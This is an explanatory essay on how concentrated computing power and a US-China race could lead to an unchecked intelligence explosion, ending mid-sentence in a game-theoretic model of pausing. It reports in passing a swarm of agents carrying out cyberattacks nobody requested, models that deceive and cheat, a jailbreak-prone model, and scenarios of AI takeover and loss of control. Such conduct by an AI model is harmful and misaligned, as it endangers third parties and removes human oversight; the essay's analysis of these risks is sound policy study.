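# Computing Power, the AI Race and the Risk of an Unchecked Intelligence Explosion

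## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An unchecked intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and make years of progress in a few months, while nobody outside the project can slow it down or resist whoever controls the result. AI research depends on computing power, and companies in a few countries, above all the United States, hold most of the world's AI computing power. One argument concludes that the best-equipped company or country could gain a wide lead over all the others, and that it would skip safety work for fear of coming second. People dispute almost every step of this argument, including whether a wide lead makes a disaster more or less likely.

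### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would deliver the same total performance. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) divides its share of compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers takes compute because a model has to run on a chip each time someone asks it something, which engineers call inference. Capability research makes models better at their tasks, and safety research looks for ways to keep them reliable and under human control. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. Gan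 (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model on this conflict, in which a developer has one stock of compute and must take any extra for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers longer to prepare, whereas taking it from customers does not.

Few companies publish how they divide their chips. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between serving users and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the R&D half probably went to exploration. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs for released models. The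 rest went to experiments, machine-generated training data and other research.

Safety work seems to get a small share of compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute during about a week in July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That estimate covers one company over a short period and depends on how the company classified its own work. Pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up, would change the proportions a great deal. In a made-up example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), capability research takes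 66% of a developer's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and customers get 51%.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is an example of safety research losing out in the competition for chips. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than humans, and publicly promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports from half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never came near that share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI, which disbanded the team in May 2024, did not comment, and the sources disagreed about when the problems began. Nobody had defined the promise, and one source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. Even if OpenAI had provided the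 promised compute, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of its compute at the start of that period would have been little more than 1% of the total at the end.

### From Good's machine to an automated workforce

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after building the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it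 under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage with this condition. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, leaves out the condition. Good was concerned about control but also wanted such a machine soon, and the abstract of his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

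Good's ultraintelligence is now usually called superintelligence, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised with his 2014 book of that title. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

Good wrote about a single machine, but current accounts describe something more like a workforce. They start from AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This is well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

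As AI systems get better at research, Chan and colleagues argue, a developer runs many copies of them as additional research staff. The larger staff finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which make the next generation of systems more capable and more efficient. The same chips then support a bigger and better staff, and the cycle repeats. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They call the evidence for it preliminary, since good ideas may get harder to find, experiments also need chips, and some tasks may be hard to automate.

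This loop requires no new chips, which is why it is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Forethought also describes two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

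These differences in speed affect who gains power. Forethought expects that a software-driven explosion would most likely happen first in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also depends on better chips, the leader needs parts of the supply chain held by Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it depends on factories and robots, China and the Gulf states may play a large part. Unequal compute is therefore most worrying in the software-driven case, where a developer can make a lot of progress with the chips it already has.

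### A decisive lead, and two kinds of race

Bostrom's book also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what a winner might gain: a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than being first or strongest. Advocates of racing tend to use other terms. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats all three phrases as meaning the same thing.

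Whether anyone's lead could grow that large depends heavily on speed. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if the capacity to do AI research suddenly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought such a sudden change fairly unlikely, and wrote that the same change would not matter much if it came slowly.

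Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might get there first, and the term covers two different contests. Frontier developers compete with each other for customers, revenue and chips. States, in this debate nearly always the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. The compute gap between those two countries is wide, but the gap between the leading American companies is narrow enough that Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 overlap. SpaceX even rents part of its computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A developer worried about losing its place next quarter therefore has more reason to watch a domestic rival than a foreign power. The options for slowing the two contests also differ, because a government can order companies under its jurisdiction to slow down, but no authority can give that order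 to two governments.

Mateusz dates the rise of the explicit case for a race between states to 2024, when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published influential essays and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its annual report, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. He separates four claims that are usually made together: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage; the United States could get such AI soon enough to justify the investment; American dominance would be good; and racing remains the country's best option even after its rivals react. Someone can believe that such AI is possible and still think that racing for it would leave the United States worse off than before.

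### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the argument from unequal compute to an unchecked explosion looks like this:

1. Compute is concentrated. One country, and a handful of companies within it, control far more AI chips than their rivals elsewhere.
2. More compute means faster AI research once AI does the research. Chips then supply the researchers as well as the experiments.
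3. That research feeds on itself, and progress explodes.
4. A small lead then becomes a decisive one. A rival a few months behind at the start may be the equivalent of years behind by the end.
5. The prospect of this makes leader and followers cut safety work, which takes time and chips that could go to moving faster.
6. No outside body can check the process in time.

If AI research does not accelerate itself, a developer with more compute still progresses faster, but there is much less reason to expect a modest lead to turn into domination. If it does accelerate itself but compute is spread evenly, several developers could take off at about the same time, and the risk would come more from the speed of progress than from any one winner. For a lead to become decisive, followers must also stay behind. Denain and Wu argue that they might not, because a company that learns what works from frontier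 developers can skip much of the experimentation that uses up R&D compute. Their evidence for this is thin. They looked at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and only MiniMax clearly used its compute in the way this explanation predicts.

The premise about safety is unusual because it requires only that leaders believe winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. They may race even if no such advantage exists, and Mateusz warns that both countries could chase an advantage neither can get and end up in something like a nuclear stand-off.

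Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen where outsiders cannot see it. They add that current reporting rules either do not cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. That would help outsiders see more at one company, but it would not by itself give them the power to stop anything.

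### What "unchecked" means

An explosion can be unchecked because it has no brake, or because its winner has no counterweight.

An intelligence explosion would lack a brake because of its pace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a twentieth century that runs ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would take the same course in less time if everything sped up equally, but human thought, negotiation and institutional schedules do not speed up with technology. Decisions therefore get worse just as more of them become hard to reverse.

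Chan and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states restrain each other only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. An intelligence explosion controlled by one party could end that condition and leave its power without a counterweight. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a government that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

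Either problem can occur without the other. When several rivals accelerate side by side, nothing slows them down, though each still has to reckon with the others. A single government project could go slowly and carefully and leave nobody able to oppose it. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other. Chan and colleagues worry that badly designed powers to slow AI research would let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Forethought recommends distributing data centres across democratic countries so that no one can monopolise them, which would help keep power divided but may also add competitors to the race.

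### Where the camps part

Much of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, because a compute gap could affect safety in opposite ways. The gap may frighten the country that is behind. If that country expects to lose everything, it has little reason to hold back, so it cuts corners, steals what it can or threatens force, and the leader speeds up in response. Or the gap may reassure the leader, who can use some months of the lead for safety work and still finish first, which a developer with a close rival cannot do. On both views, people cut safety because they are afraid of losing. The dispute is over whether a wider gap increases or reduces that fear, and therefore whether keeping chips from a rival makes the world safer or more dangerous.

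There are three main positions. The first is that a large compute advantage lets a responsible leader proceed cautiously. The second is that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also raises the risk of war, loss of control over the AI, or tyranny at home. The third is that no lead will be decisive, because progress will hit bottlenecks, rivals will catch up, or even a very large technological lead will not be enough for domination.

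## The case for keeping a compute lead and spending it on safety

People who want the United States to stay far ahead in AI often also want it to be ready to slow down. These goals are compatible because the leader can spend some of its lead time on safety work and still finish first.

### Lead time as a safety budget

The best-known version of this argument is in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its holder a decisive military advantage, and thinks a lead of only months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. He argues that an American win is not certain, because China could make good enough AI chips on older production lines at perhaps two to three times the cost, build power stations far faster than the United States, and steal the algorithms.

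Aschenbrenner is most afraid of a tight race. During the intelligence explosion, developers will have to work out how to trust and control systems smarter than themselves. They may need to delay for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of their compute from capability research to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Their lead over the nearest rival determines whether they can do this without falling behind. Aschenbrenner compares a two-month lead with a two-year lead. If the rival keeps up its pace, a six-month delay turns the first into a four-month deficit and reduces the second to eighteen months. He calls using the lead for such a delay "cashing in" part of it. He expects that the United States would take no precautions at all if it were only two months ahead.

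An agreement by both sides to slow down would make such a budget unnecessary, but Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is fanciful because of the risk of breakout, in which one party advances secretly or suddenly. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so building a few more in secret would have gained little. If a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated to get that lead would win the race. He therefore proposes a deal only once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power and backed the rules with its military.

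This argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If months could be decisive, a long lead is valuable and a treaty looks hopeless. Someone who expects a slower takeoff has less reason to accept either conclusion.

### From a few months to two years

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets out how the United States could get a lead about as long as the one Aschenbrenner wanted. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, though it calls this uncertain. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington acts soon.

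Anthropic disagrees with some observers who expect a shortage of chips to push Chinese developers towards cleverer methods that make up for it. It argues that finding those methods also takes compute, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, and that this feedback between compute and better methods strengthens as AI does more of the research. In its words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". By this reasoning, Chinese developers should already be falling steadily behind, but Anthropic gives two reasons why they have stayed close.

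Chinese companies still get American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also use chips in other countries remotely, which current controls do not prevent because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic wants the government to close the chip loopholes, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, make this kind of distillation clearly illegal and promote exports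 of American AI.

The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028, one with these measures and one without. With them, China does not reach the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Without them, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Anthropic expects this to damage safety in both countries. Companies with close rivals would release models faster and skip prudent tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

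Anthropic's evidence on safety is mostly about Chinese developers. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, but they provide little evidence on whether a wider lead makes the leader more careful. The paper relies on reasoning about incentives for that claim.

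Even in the paper's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, American companies keep releasing much stronger models, and nobody has given up any of the lead for the sake of safety. The lead gives democracies time to write rules for AI, but the paper does not recommend slowing down.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive recommended it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet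 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

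According to Bauschard's critical reply, *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, since otherwise those projects could pull ahead. His plan therefore also depends on export controls to create the time that slowing down would use up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei still wants the United States to maintain export controls while it pursues coordination with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the three bills Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

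The US lead is not yet long enough. Amodei wants a year or two. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on the compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, and they doubt that even this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. By Amodei's rule, the United States could not accept a year's delay today unless China slowed down as well. It could if it had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May.

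China might slow down even without an agreement. The newsletter essay *America First* calls it very plausible that pacing American AI would also slow progress in open models (models that anyone can download) from the rest of the world. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. How much more time this would leave for safety work depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. People who think distillation explains most of that progress should expect a large effect.

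### Counting the lead in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) addresses the problem that the lead is only months long by measuring compute separately from research. He takes the safety case for pacing, or running research below full speed, as given and asks only whether it is compatible with American national security. In his view, the US leads China by a few months in research but by several years in compute, with about nine times as much. Pacing would use up some of the research lead, but the US would keep its chips, and companies could still deploy AI as widely as they liked.

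The idea predates the debate about pacing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares the United States to a manufacturer with ten times as many factories as its competitor, China. China can still build competitive models, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, but it cannot try as many approaches or serve as many customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise separates the race in compute, where it says America is far ahead, from the races in models and applications.

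Parrack thinks the extra chips would help a slower United States in two ways. First, they would let it run more AI researchers and experiments. It could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute on research as China, lengthen its lead, and still have plenty left for safety and security. Second, the chips could run more AI workers outside research. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

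He also suspects that pacing may not slow a developer much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A developer that avoids such accidents might get as far as one that sprints. OpenAI's bad year is good evidence that sprinting can cause delays, but weaker evidence that pacing would lose no time, since a slower developer can have accidents too.

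Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies, which compete with each other, could not. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals do not matter, only whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the Americans. CSIS thought China had enough to equal the leading American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000 chips.

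Parrack calculates that if China put half of all its compute into research, each frontier American company could match that with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one and each country uses half a unit for research, the United States keeps 8.5 units and China keeps half a unit. This counts the United States as a single developer. If four American companies each used half a unit, seven units would remain and the ratio would still be 14 to 1. Pooling its compute may also help China less over time, because CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

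A more worrying objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. Parrack's safety margin consists of chips, so every chip that leaks to China reduces it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Smuggling on this scale narrows a nine-to-one gap without closing it, and China cannot quickly replace American chips with its own. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because the most advanced production lines depend on a machine that only one company, in the Netherlands, has ever built. The margin could disappear faster if Washington decided to sell chips to China. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed American policy between a transactional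 approach to China and robust enforcement, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident, by slowing down too much or misjudging how close China is. On Parrack's numbers, it could recover. Most of its compute would be outside research, and companies could move it back. He also thinks that at equal capability, a leading American company might do research nearly twice as fast as its Chinese counterpart. But someone would have to notice the mistake in time, and if Aschenbrenner is right that months can decide the race, a correction could easily come too late. This is a problem for Parrack's position, because pacing also seems most necessary when an intelligence explosion is very fast.

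### Real, safe from thieves, and spent

The plan depends on the lead being real, and Bauschard doubts that "a lead in AI" means anything definite. One country could have the best model while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A model that is ahead in September may be behind in October. He argues that what matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Compute is easier to count than "AI leadership", which helps Parrack's case, but a country still has to turn its chips into an ability like this before they protect anyone.

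Theft threatens a lead in research much more than a lead in compute. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could trivially infiltrate American AI companies, and that a thief could pass on the key algorithmic recipes in an hour-long call. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not need to train one. China could use a stolen automated researcher to begin its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the country that built it. Parrack calls an unprotected lead "functionally illusory", and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that frontier developers are not on track to keep out a hostile state. He treats this as another reason to pace, since companies would have more time to improve their security. But security has to improve first, because a leader that slows down while a rival can still copy its newest model loses its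 lead. The best reason to measure a lead in compute, as Parrack does, is that nobody can copy a data centre.

A compute lead also doesn't guarantee caution, because someone still has to choose it. In September 2026, President Donald Trump declined to. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, wants minimal regulation to keep the United States dominant, and, like his allies, dismisses the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. He treats dominance as a reason not to be cautious, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei think it gives the United States room for caution. His government has since moved slightly towards caution. Amodei welcomes its plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with American companies, which recommends steps similar to the outside evaluators Amodei proposed.

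A company cannot use the country's lead to slow down on its own, because a domestic competitor would overtake it. Amodei's plan therefore requires companies to coordinate. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support, so a company that wants to be careful still has to persuade the government to help.

### A seller's interest and a rival's fear

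Much of this case comes from Anthropic, which would profit from it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the company, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Controls on those chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a ban on distillation protects its products from imitation. The defence industry has also profited from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense, while the idea of an AI race was taking hold in Washington.

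In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei is very concerned about the risks, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf is also not satisfied by embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. He replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

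Anthropic does stand to gain from the proposal. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and an agreement that slows everyone down while preserving their positions benefits whoever is ahead. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and even critics of Anthropic accept parts of this one. Mowshowitz complains that the company is racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Yet Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and he supports the three export-control bills. Anthropic's interest is most a reason for doubt when only Anthropic can check a claim, such as how much Chinese developers have gained by distilling its models.

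A plan to widen the American lead may also provoke China. Critics such as Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuse Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI as capable as humans, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the companies' work before the lead became durable.

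Aschenbrenner sees the same danger. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because each side will want to disable the other's data centres before it falls permanently behind. His remedy is the deal that the United States offers once it is clearly winning. But China would receive the offer just when it had the most to gain from a last-minute attack, and it would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. A tight race also creates incentives for a first strike, so this is not a decisive argument for letting China catch up. Still, the months gained from export controls are worth less than they appear, because each extra month of lead also gives China more reason to attack.

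Anthropic believes the prospects for productive talks with China are best when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants Washington to use a threat, which he calls throttling, to bargain for a mutual deal. But he thinks China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, the United States can use its advantage to obtain a mutual slowdown, but it may have to give up the promise of staying ahead to get one.

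## The case that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

The United States might lose less than it seems by giving up the promise of staying ahead. Some critics think that winning a race to superintelligence would not make the winner secure, and that trying to win is the main danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions that lead people to favour racing, but argue that those same assumptions make a race too dangerous to enter.

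### What a decisive advantage would bring with it

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. A state that rejected either assumption would have little reason to race.

A decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see defeat coming and interfere in time. The advantage would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, because a country that could still destroy its enemy's cities could resist coercion.

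These conditions make war more likely. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other largely because each could retaliate, so a country about to lose that ability has a reason to attack while it still can. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

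They consider three ways to race without this risk and think none would work. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States might hide its progress, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give away a project of this size. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but it would expect that only in a close race, where neither side has time to spare for safety. Weak security would let China steal the research and erase the American lead, while strong security would give China more reason to use force.

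A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the country is to lose control, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that can defeat every army can also defeat its makers. If its abilities grow suddenly, methods that controlled one generation may not work on the next, and researchers will have little time to find new ones.

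Advocates of racing usually want to protect democracy from authoritarian rule, but winning could end democracy in the United States, even if the superintelligence obeyed its makers. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this danger because it calls for speed and secrecy, which leave the public little say in how the technology is used.

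A country has to survive all three dangers, so moderate risks compound. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 51% chance of surviving all three. These numbers are only an illustration, and someone who thinks all three risks are small will not find the argument persuasive.

The danger of war depends on the rival taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that governments do in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. That could change once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. But the risk of losing control exists whether or not governments believe in it, and the same complacency would lead them to underestimate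 it.

Rendall and his co-authors also describe how racing could lead to an unintended war. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, and current tests measure it poorly. Each side might therefore enter a crisis believing it was stronger, or unaware that a secret cyberattack had already disabled its defences. Racing would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. A weaker nuclear power might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

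### Why speed hurts safety research

Supporters of racing reply that slower AI progress would also slow safety progress, because researchers need advanced models to study and those models can do some of the research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) answers this argument in detail. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

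Much safety research produces warnings by testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting what the next models will do and looking for hidden goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capability stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show when the AI is about to cross that level, but this helps only if the developer is able to stop.

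Racing also reduces how much each model can contribute to safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, a new model replaces the old one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work. As a result, they have done less safety work by the time they reach any given level of capability. A developer could compensate by assigning more chips to safety, but competition pushes developers to use those chips for capabilities.

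Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophes they consider credible, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. Rapid disruption could weaken institutions until they collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI until they no longer controlled anything important. Preventing the other four takes laws, treaties and institutions, and developing AI faster does not produce these any sooner.

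They also argue that the possibility of an intelligence explosion weakens the case for racing. The faster the explosion, the harder it is for a country to keep control of its AI, and a country that loses control also loses the decisive advantage that advocates of racing expect an explosion to bring.

### A problem of trust

Advocates of racing often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

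Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and change three of its payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is less certain than advocates of racing think. They then raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. With these payoffs, a side that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too.

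The payoffs also determine how much trust each side needs. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
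| Prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Their final version | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But their numbers are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would still prefer mutual restraint, but it would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. The case for imperfect inspections therefore depends on winning alone being almost as bad as a mutual race. That is more plausible if the winner risks war and tyranny than if it meets no resistance and can take its time.

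### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model in which one country is ahead. A leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. If they make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)),

where D is its lead in capability and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no lead, each side has an even chance. With little uncertainty, even a small lead makes victory almost certain.

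Racing is faster but less safe. Roussel and colleagues set the safety level s, the probability that the winner avoids catastrophe, at 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for a country that pauses. A country that races while the other pauses gets a speed bonus of (1 − s)/σ, equivalent to adding 0.15 to its lead. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" in this model is closer to developing slowly and safely than to stopping.

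If the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.1 and both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A country that races alone gets a speed bonus of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. This bonus would raise the leader's chance to 1/(1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92%, and the follower's from 27% to 62%. The follower therefore has more to gain by breaking a mutual pause.

What stops it from doing so is the cost of catastrophe, C, which both countries pay. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. When the leader pauses, the follower can expect 0.27 from pausing and 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. These are equal when C is about 2.8, so the follower prefers to pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad as winning would be good. In general, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

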